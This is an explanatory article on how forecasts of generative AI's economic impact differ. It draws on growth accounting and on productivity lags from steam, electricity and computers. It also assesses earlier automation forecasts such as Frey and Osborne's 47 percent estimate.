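# How fast generative AI will change work and production: forecasts, evidence and the record of earlier technologies

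## What a forecast of AI's economic effect has to predict

Generative AI refers to AI systems, chiefly large language models, that produce text, code, images or actions on request. It became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Since then, economists, banks, international organisations and AI companies have made very different forecasts of the technology's effect on output, wages and jobs.

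Near the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add at most 0.66 percent to US total factor productivity (TFP, a measure of efficiency defined below) over ten years, or just under 0.07 of a percentage point a year. Near the high end, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which US gross domestic product (GDP) grows by 15.4 percent a year in 2030, against 2 percent without AI. The paper does not assign the scenario a probability or call it a prediction.

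Part of this gap comes from the units. Acemoglu's figure is an addition to the yearly growth of efficiency, averaged over a decade, while the 15.4 percent is the total growth rate of GDP at the end of an accelerating path. As extra yearly growth, the two differ by a factor of about 200. Acemoglu has GDP up by between 0.9 and 1.6 percent after ten years, while the extreme scenario has it up by 32 percent in 2030, so the effects on the size of the economy still differ by a factor of 20 to 35. Published comparisons often don't convert forecasts to the same units. Economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists forecasts from +0.07 to +30 percent in one column of "annual excess growth", but some are for TFP, some for output per worker and some for world output.

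### Productivity and capital

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) illustrates the difference with three trench-digging firms in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* Alice employs ten people with shovels. Bob employs two people and uses an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but produces more with them.

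| Firm | Workers | Excavator, at its cost in workers | Miles dug a day | Miles per worker | Miles per unit of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carlos | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is the same. The difference comes from capital deepening, which is a rise in capital per worker. It raises labour productivity without raising TFP. Carlos uses the same inputs as Bob but is 50 percent more productive on both measures, perhaps because of better scheduling or more skilled operators.

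The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates growth in an economy's labour productivity as the sum of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), growth in capital per unit of labour multiplied by capital's share of costs, and a smaller term for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. In 2025 labour productivity in US private business outside farming rose by 2.2 percent. According to BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital 0.9 and changes in the workforce 0.4 (the figures don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding).

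The distinction matters for AI because firms are spending heavily on data centres and chips. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, called "substantial", AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030 but GDP by 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, so treating the GDP figure as a gain in efficiency would overstate AI's effect on efficiency more than twofold.

### A higher level or faster growth

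A technology can make an economy richer once or make it grow faster permanently. The two are easy to confuse because even a one-off gain takes years to arrive.

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek gave an example in 2023, which Cunningham reproduces. If generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and such work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60). Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, which looks in the statistics like a lasting rise in the growth rate but ends after the ten years. If productivity would have grown by 1.5 percent a year anyway, output after twenty years is a little under 60 percent higher than at the start, compared with about a third higher without AI. If AI also speeds up invention, so that growth is one point a year faster throughout, output nearly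 doubles over the twenty years.

Whether that last step is realistic depends on research. Korinek co-wrote both papers, and the later one is far more cautious. In its model, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a one-time boost to research raises the level of technology in the long run but not its growth rate. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low because the model leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed itself up.

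Small differences in annual growth add up to large differences in output over a decade. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects potential GDP, the output that the US economy can sustain, to grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year after that, or 21 percent over the ten years from 2026. An extra half a point a year would raise that to 27 percent and leave the economy 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. US GDP was about $31 trillion at the start of 2026, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, so the extra growth would be worth roughly $1.9 trillion a year by the end of the ten years. CBO's baseline already includes a boost of 0.1 of a point a year from AI, as AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* notes, so adding a full AI forecast to it would count that boost twice.

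In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. People would become twice as rich in that time with growth of only 4.7 percent a year, and ten times as rich with growth of 16.6 percent a year.

### Capability, use and effect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that such forecasts must predict both what AI systems will be able to do and how they will spread through the economy. It helps to split the forecasts further into three questions: what AI can do, how widely and intensively people use it, and how that use affects output and jobs.

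AI capabilities in December 2026 are well ahead of what most published forecasts considered. The strongest models draft and summarise documents, analyse data, write and test software, and work as agents, carrying out a long chain of steps on one instruction. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that at the current pace AI would manage well-defined software tasks of several days by 2030, which already looks cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites tests in which each generation of models completes longer software tasks than the last. It also cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools to speed up AI research. Acemoglu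 left AI's effect on science out of his 2024 estimate because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. That omission is harder to defend now, although turning a mathematical result into a product would still take much more work.

Economists usually quantify AI's capability by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure is an upper limit on the share of tasks AI will affect, and often well above the actual share. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that 20 percent of US work tasks are exposed, then assumes that AI can profitably perform only 23 percent of those within the decade, which is under 5 percent of all tasks. Korinek and colleagues use a measure called "observed exposure", which, despite its name, tracks the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's model Claude at work.

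Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, workers and tasks after its invention. A technology can spread quickly through one of these and slowly through another. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but that figure counts people who had only tried the website. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues estimate AI's share of the work it could affect at only 10 percent in mid-2026, because firms that adopt it use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

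The effect of this use on output depends on how much each use saves. The effect on jobs also depends on whether AI does a task in a worker's place (automation) or helps the worker do it (augmentation), so a forecaster can be right about productivity and badly wrong about employment. If AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, for example, the gain in efficiency is the same whether the lawyer works twice as fast or the firm does the review without a lawyer. But when a firm automates the review, all the pay for it goes to the owners of the machines, even if the saving is tiny.

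Korinek and colleagues' arithmetic makes the split concrete. In their substantial scenario AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030, people use it for 40 percent of the occasions on which those tasks come up, and each use cuts the cost by 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). Labour earns 60 percent of income. The gain in TFP is then roughly

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. Now keep the capability figure exactly as it is and suppose that use stays at its mid-2026 level of 10 percent. The gain falls to 0.8 percent. A forecaster who had foreseen the technology perfectly would have overstated its effect on productivity fourfold.

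### Right about the technology, wrong about the economy

People who agree about the technology already disagree about its effect on growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas think the explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4 or 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines now make cheaply, rather than turning to things that still need human labour or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI also has to automate research, without setting off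 cyber incidents that destroy much of the value.

Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists still forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent. Their reasons, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, included that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build and that businesses take time to fit new tools into their work. Most of the disagreement among the experts was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

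*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the view that sufficiently capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own deployment, in which case past rates of diffusion would be a poor guide to future ones. Nobody can test this view on present data because it concerns systems more capable than those now in use. The muted effects so far also provide little evidence for choosing between forecasts, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027.

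### What to compare AI with

Forecasters turn to history where they lack direct evidence. A base rate is how often, how fast or how strongly something happened in comparable past cases, and those cases are the reference class. Many economists place AI among the general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. (The abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to have all three features, and the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches much the same conclusion. Both acknowledge that the gains may be slow to appear, and Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on overall productivity so far.

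Even within that class, the forecast depends on which technology AI is compared with. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose 2024 estimates Cunningham summarises, calculated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if its effect matched that of electricity in 1920s Europe, and by 0.8 points if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000.

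## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Electricity raised productivity most in the 1920s and computers did so around 2000, in each case roughly forty to fifty years after the technology first went on sale. Aghion and Bunel took their comparisons from these two periods. Steam took even longer. Economic historians know this from growth accounting, which attributes part of an economy's growth to a single technology.

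### How growth accounting works

Labour productivity grows because workers have more capital or because TFP rises. To isolate one technology, economists split each of those sources in two. They separate the equipment that embodies the technology from all other capital, and efficiency gains in making that equipment from all other efficiency gains. The technology's contribution is then

(equipment's share of national income × growth in equipment per worker) + (equipment makers' share of output × their TFP growth).

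Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve popularised this approach for computers in 2000. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied it to Britain's steam engines, railways and steamships in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). Between 1870 and 1910, factory steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and the engines earned about 2.2 percent of national income, so the additional engines contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or 0.09 percentage points a year, to productivity growth. Crafts estimated the efficiency term from the cost of running one horsepower for a year, which fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910 at constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which is 0.05 points a year over the forty years. Factory engines therefore added 0.14 points a year in total.

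The formula also explains much of the delay. Horsepower per worker grew slightly faster in 1760–1800 than in 1870–1910, but the additional engines contributed only 0.004 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the earlier period, less than a twentieth of their contribution in the later one, because income from engines was then only 0.1 percent of national income. Even very rapid growth in a new kind of equipment adds little to overall growth while the equipment is a tiny part of the economy.

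The method has several weaknesses, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- It misses spillovers, meaning gains to users beyond what they pay for the equipment, such as a better factory layout. These end up in the TFP of the rest of the economy, mixed with everything else that raised efficiency.
- It gives a gross figure. Without steam, investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps water wheels or canals. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued for this reason that only the efficiency term should count, which would halve steam's peak contribution from 0.41 to 0.21 points.
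- It depends on how statisticians measure prices. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to the figure for computers.
- It depends on what counts as the technology. An earlier version of the steam paper, Crafts (2003), left out steamships and put steam's contribution in 1870–1910 at 0.21 points instead of 0.31.

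The table gives results for all three technologies. The electricity figures come from Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), and the computer figures come from Oliner and Sichel's 2002 update, which also covers software and telecoms equipment.

| | Steam, Britain | Electricity, United States | Computers, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1712 (Newcomen's engine), 1776 (Watt's) | 1882 | 1951 |
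| Adoption | 21% of steam, water and wind power in 1800, 47% in 1830, 90% in 1870 | Under 5% of factory drive in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919, 78% in 1929 | 3.3% of national income in 1974–90, 5.3% in 1991–95, 6.3% in 1996–2001 |
| Earlier contribution, points a year | 0.01–0.02 before 1830, 0.20 in 1830–50 | About half that of computers in 1974–90 | 0.68 in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 |
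| Peak period | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| Peak contribution, points a year | 0.41 | 0.98, or about 0.3 without spillovers | 1.79 |
| Years from first use to peak | About 75–95 from Watt | About 40–45 | About 45–50 |

### Steam

Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because early engines were expensive to run. Water power remained cheaper for many users, and steam did not match it as a source of power until 1830. The annual cost of steam power to a Manchester textile mill was £20.4 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

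High-pressure steam made steam power cheaper by reducing the coal it needed. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, adopted high pressure decades before the Lancashire mills did. The mills had cheap coal and needed a reliable supply of power, so high pressure was not worth adopting there until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

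Steam also spread slowly in shipping. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that period carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. As late as 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. Railways spread much faster after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in them equalled 30 percent of Britain's GDP. Railways account for 0.26 of the 0.41 percentage points that steam contributed to productivity growth in its peak period.

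Spillovers probably don't change this picture much. In his 2001 paper, Crafts tested the extreme assumption that steam caused all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. This adds 0.22 percentage points a year, but steam's contribution in the early railway age is still below that of computers before 1995. Spillovers may have been larger after 1850, since better engines and cheaper shipping let factories grow and countries specialise, but nobody has measured them convincingly. If anything, counting them would put steam's largest contribution even later.

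### The factory that swapped its engine for a motor

Factories delayed electricity's effect on productivity more than motors did. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and the first factory machines probably ran on it a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs what happened next from the reports of engineers who witnessed it.

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth across the building.

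At first, factory owners replaced only the steam engine. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in its basement near the old steam engines, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

A swap like this couldn't save much because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. In the next stage, called group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft, so workers could switch off the groups they weren't using. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, which would lower total costs by less than 1 percent.

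The large gains came from unit drive, where every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. New factories could also be lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and his reports came from manufacturers who had already switched, so the average gain was probably smaller. But even a 5 percent rise in output would have been worth several times the saving on coal.

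Few owners rebuilt their factories straight away. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's maximum load. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give a more important reason: the old factories still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. Utility electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914–17, when large regional power stations began to lower its price. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they designed around unit drive.

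Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1909–19 and by 5.3 percent a year in 1919–29, when productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made electricity the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrive late, in this case about forty years after the first power stations.

Electricity's share of the surge is less certain than the timing. Of the 0.98 points of growth a year that Crafts attributes to electricity in the 1920s, only about 0.3 come directly from motors, generators and power stations. The other 0.7 is an estimate of spillovers, based on a statistical comparison by David and Wright in which TFP growth accelerated more in industries that switched to unit drive faster. From this they attributed 2.4 points of manufacturing's yearly TFP growth to unit drive, and manufacturing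 was about 30 percent of the economy (2.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7). But the industries that switched fastest may have been improving for other reasons too.

Crafts later helped to weaken the estimate. In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) rebuilt the American data for 1899–1941 and found lower TFP growth than in the older figures. In a 2017 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017), they also rejected spillovers from electricity as the main driver of TFP growth. They credited an economy in which new firms and methods readily displaced old ones. The 0.98 is therefore better treated as a high estimate than as a midpoint.

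Changes in the labour market also gave American employers a strong incentive to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. British manufacturers adopted the same motors, but their TFP growth rose only from 0.6 percent a year before the war to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. In Japan the rate rose from 2.2 percent in 1908–20 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s. TFP growth increased in all three countries as factories electrified, which is good evidence that electrification mattered, but the size of the gain depended heavily on local conditions.

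### Computers and Solow's paradox

The US Census Bureau received its first UNIVAC, one of the earliest commercial computers, in 1951. Thirty-six years later Robert Solow, the MIT economist who developed the TFP calculation, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox.

Later estimates suggest that computers were raising measured productivity after all. US labour productivity grew by only 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90, and Oliner and Sichel estimate that computers, software and telecoms equipment contributed 0.68 points of that, or half. Growth was weak because the rest of the economy contributed so little. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

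Part of the paradox remains, though. The 0.68 comes from producing computer equipment more efficiently and giving workers more of it, and spillovers of the kind that electricity may have brought to factories were hard to find. The economist Kevin Stiroh compared industries over 1974–91 and could not detect any effect of computer investment on their TFP growth. Studies of individual firms in the 1990s did find gains some years after the investment, once firms had changed how they worked. An IMF article (2025) argues that each technology needed its own reorganisation: steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines and computers changed administrative work.

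Labour productivity growth then rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and related equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. Over two-fifths of the 1.79 points came from the industries that made the equipment, where chips were improving extremely quickly, and the rest came from the growing stock of equipment in use.

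Economists found it hard to tell at the time whether computer users were also becoming more efficient. Figures available in 2001 showed that TFP growth outside the production of computer equipment had more than doubled after 1995, to 1.13 percent a year, and many economists took this as evidence of spillovers. A year later, with revised data and the recession year of 2001 included, the figure for the late 1990s was only 0.47 percent, lower than in 1991–95. Data covering the whole period to 2004 again showed a clear acceleration.

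The boom ended in about 2004. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated that labour productivity grew 3.06 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.56 percent in 2004–12, the same rate as in 1974–95. Information technology's contribution fell from 1.50 percentage points to 0.64, which explains a little over half of the slowdown. The financial crisis can't have started the slowdown, since growth had weakened before 2008. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it intensively, as one would expect if firms had finished a one-off reorganisation.

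In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) expect general-purpose technologies to raise growth for longer than an invention like the light bulb, because further inventions keep following them. The light bulb's direct effect on growth ended once workplaces had installed it. Computers kept improving after 2004, and smartphones and cloud computing followed, but productivity growth still returned to its old rate. Judging by computers, even a general-purpose technology that is still improving may speed up growth for only about a decade.

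### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes work that the national accounts mostly don't record as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this distorts measured productivity in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). While firms redesign their processes and retrain their staff, measured productivity is too low, because the statistics include the hours spent but not the value of what those hours create. Later, measured productivity grows too fast, because firms produce more using an asset that the statistics never counted. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

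Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. In the first year, it moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. The redesign is worth the 10 units it cost. In the second year, all 100 workers make goods again, and the new process raises output to 112. For simplicity, suppose the redesign lasts only that year. It then has to bring in 11 units to recover its cost and earn a normal return of 10 percent.

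| | Before | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Goods plus the value of the redesign | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| Workers plus the use of the redesign | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 24 percent, but true productivity doesn't change in the first period and rises by about 1 percent in the second. Of the 22 additional units of goods in the second period, 10 come from workers going back to production, 11 from the return on the redesign and 1 from a gain in efficiency.

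The general formula follows from adding the hidden investment to output and the hidden capital to inputs. True TFP growth is the growth of all output, including the hidden investment, minus the growth of all inputs, including the hidden capital, with each item weighted by its size relative to measured output. Official TFP growth leaves out both hidden items. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ (hidden capital's income share × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth).

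Early on, hidden investment grows quickly while little hidden capital is in use, so official figures understate productivity growth. Once investment levels off and the capital is in use, they overstate it. If the two effects eventually balance, the official figures are accurate again.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US TFP in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level, which missed the effect of hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of those investments from the stock market, where investors valued firms with a lot of computer capital at far more than the capital had cost. If share prices were high for other reasons, such as market power, the estimate is too large.

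The J-curve helps explain why weak productivity growth doesn't prove that a new technology has failed. But weak growth isn't evidence for the J-curve either, because a technology with little value would produce the same early figures. Telling the two cases apart requires direct evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation. Mismeasurement also can't explain why factories took forty years to electrify, since most of them really hadn't changed how they worked.

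### Have the lags become shorter?

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled a much larger sample in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). It covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars, telephones, personal computers and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but this lag varied widely between countries and between technologies. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another.

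Some of this acceleration may come from the data, which end in the early 2000s. Personal computers, invented in the 1970s, had not existed long enough by then for any country to adopt them fifty years late, whereas steamships had. The study also measures when a technology arrived in a country, which can be decades before it affects productivity. In a follow-up, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened.

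Late adopters can also move faster because others have already worked out what to do. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. By 1930, Japan's factories had switched to electric power more fully than America's. An average over 166 countries therefore doesn't show how long the first adopter will need.

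For the pioneers, the evidence that lags have shortened depends on when one starts counting. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for computers. Counting from the microprocessor in 1971, computers took about 25 to 30 years to reach their peak contribution, clearly faster than electricity. Counting from 1951, they took 45 to 50 years, no faster than electricity. The size of the early contribution is stronger evidence for Crafts's view. Computers were adding 0.68 points a year well before their peak, more than steam ever did, although hardware alone added only about 0.46.

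### Three successes are a thin sample

Three cases are too few to establish a reliable trend, especially when their starting dates are debatable. Economists also chose these technologies because they had transformed the economy, which leaves out technologies that raised similar hopes and then disappointed, as nuclear power did after the 1950s. The average contribution of the three is therefore too high as a forecast for a new technology whose success is still uncertain. The effect on the lags is less clear, because the selection excludes both technologies that never raised productivity and those that raised it quickly but modestly.

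Baily and colleagues reproduce a longer list of 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants and writing to the internet. It doesn't solve the problem, since it too contains only successes, and nobody can do growth accounting for the waterwheel or the printing press. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some of the entries are really parts of others. Deciding what counts as a separate technology also affects the estimates. The longer list treats the railway as a technology in its own right. If Crafts had done the same, the estimated contribution of steam in 1850–70 would have been 0.15 points a year instead of 0.41, and its peak would have been 0.24 points, in 1870–1910.

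## How earlier forecasts about automation and productivity turned out

Fears that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment have spread through the United States at least four times since 1930, and each time a strong job market followed. Handel's slide presentation *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* dates these fears to the Great Depression, 1950–64, the 1980s and early 1990s, and the 2010s. Old forecasts are a different kind of evidence from studies of steam, electricity and computers. Economists chose to study those technologies after they had succeeded, while forecasters committed to a claim, and often a date, before anyone knew the result.

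### The automation debate of the 1960s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that machines would be able to do any work people could by about 1980. Mainframe computers and automated production lines arrived as the American economy went through several recessions, and some observers expected massive job losses. Congress held hearings, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did a series of studies, and in 1964 the government set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. One of its members was Robert Solow, who made his remark about computers more than twenty years later.

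The commission concluded that unemployment depended more on demand in the whole economy than on technology. Growth then picked up, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s and the issue faded, as Michael Handel (2022) recounts in a Bureau of Labor Statistics article. Tax cuts and military spending contributed to the boom. The episode shows that a strong economy could absorb the automation of the time, but it doesn't show that nobody lost a job to automation. Simon's forecast of what machines could do was badly wrong. He had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years, but it took about forty.

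Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made a more careful projection in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They used an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how many workers the United States would need in 2000 to produce a given set of goods. Rapid computerisation would reduce that number by about 20 million, or roughly 10 percent, compared with no further automation. People might buy more goods as production became cheaper, so this wasn't a forecast of 20 million unemployed. Actual US unemployment in 2000 was 4 percent.

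Their figures for particular kinds of work are easier to check. In the same scenario, clerical workers would fall from about 18 percent of the workforce in 1978 to 11 percent in 2000, and managers from 9.5 percent to about 7. Clerical workers' actual share fell only to about 14 percent, and managers' share rose to about 15 percent, although part of that rise came from a change in how the government classified jobs.

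### How 70 labels became 47 percent

In the best-known forecast of the 2010s, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two" (*The Future of Employment*, 2013).

A group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if existing computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that 37 of the 70 got a 1, including accountants, taxi drivers and dishwashers. Surgeons, waiters and plumbers were among those that got a 0.

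An algorithm then extended these labels to 702 occupations. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database rates occupations on a long list of characteristics, and Frey and Osborne picked nine that represented three obstacles to automation: handling objects in awkward spaces, creativity, and social skills. The algorithm gives each occupation a hidden score, *f*, and gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. It converts the score into a probability:

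probability of being automatable = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 2 means 88 percent. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a score near 0 because the algorithm has no similar occupation to compare it with.

To check the method, they trained the algorithm on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but labels that were consistently wrong would pass the same test.

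Finally, they classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of American jobs in 2010, or about 65 million. The cut-off is arbitrary, and when Coelli and Borland raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of jobs at high risk fell from 64 percent to 31 percent.

The 47 percent is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that resemble, on nine ratings, those a group of experts thought machines could take over completely. Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes the study as a projection of job losses, and *Oops* (2022), from the technology think tank ITIF, states that Frey and Osborne expected technology to eliminate 47 percent of jobs within 20 years. In an article for general readers, Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most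 headlines about robots taking nearly half of all jobs to this study.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated what was technically feasible, leaving out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance. That is a good answer to critics who point only to the growth in total employment.

But they also encouraged people to read the probabilities as a forecast. In the same paper they called them a rough timeline and wrote that machines were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon". In 2015 they helped the BBC build a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a submission to Britain's Research Excellence Framework. Their institution, the Oxford Martin School (2019), called the result a "startling prediction", and Frey told the New Statesman it was "the most methodologically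 solid prediction out there". So it is reasonable to ask whether the occupations they ranked as most at risk did worse than the others.

Later studies produced much lower figures, though these are not necessarily better. *Automation and the future of work*, a reply by Osborne and Frey (2018), discusses estimates of 9 percent from researchers in Mannheim and 14 percent from the OECD. Both studies allowed for people with the same job title doing different tasks. Frey objected that the OECD hadn't shown that this was why its figure was lower. Coelli and Borland had a similar doubt about the 9 percent figure, which they think is low mainly because the survey behind it sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups.

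### What happened to the jobs at risk

Coelli and Borland compared the risk scores with changes in employment across 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7 percent in high-risk occupations and about 11 percent in the rest. On average, occupations with a risk score of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than those with a score of 0, so the scores had some predictive value, but they explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in employment growth between occupations.

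An older, simpler method predicted employment growth better than the risk scores did. Economists had long sorted jobs by whether they were routine, meaning a programmer could write down the steps, and whether they were manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent in those five years, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the risk scores had no detectable relationship with employment growth.

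They blame the original labels. For example, the experts called accountants fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The experts were also told to assume that enough data were available, but collecting the data is a large part of some jobs. Although Frey and Osborne had described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, their algorithm gave higher risk scores to occupations that needed more of it.

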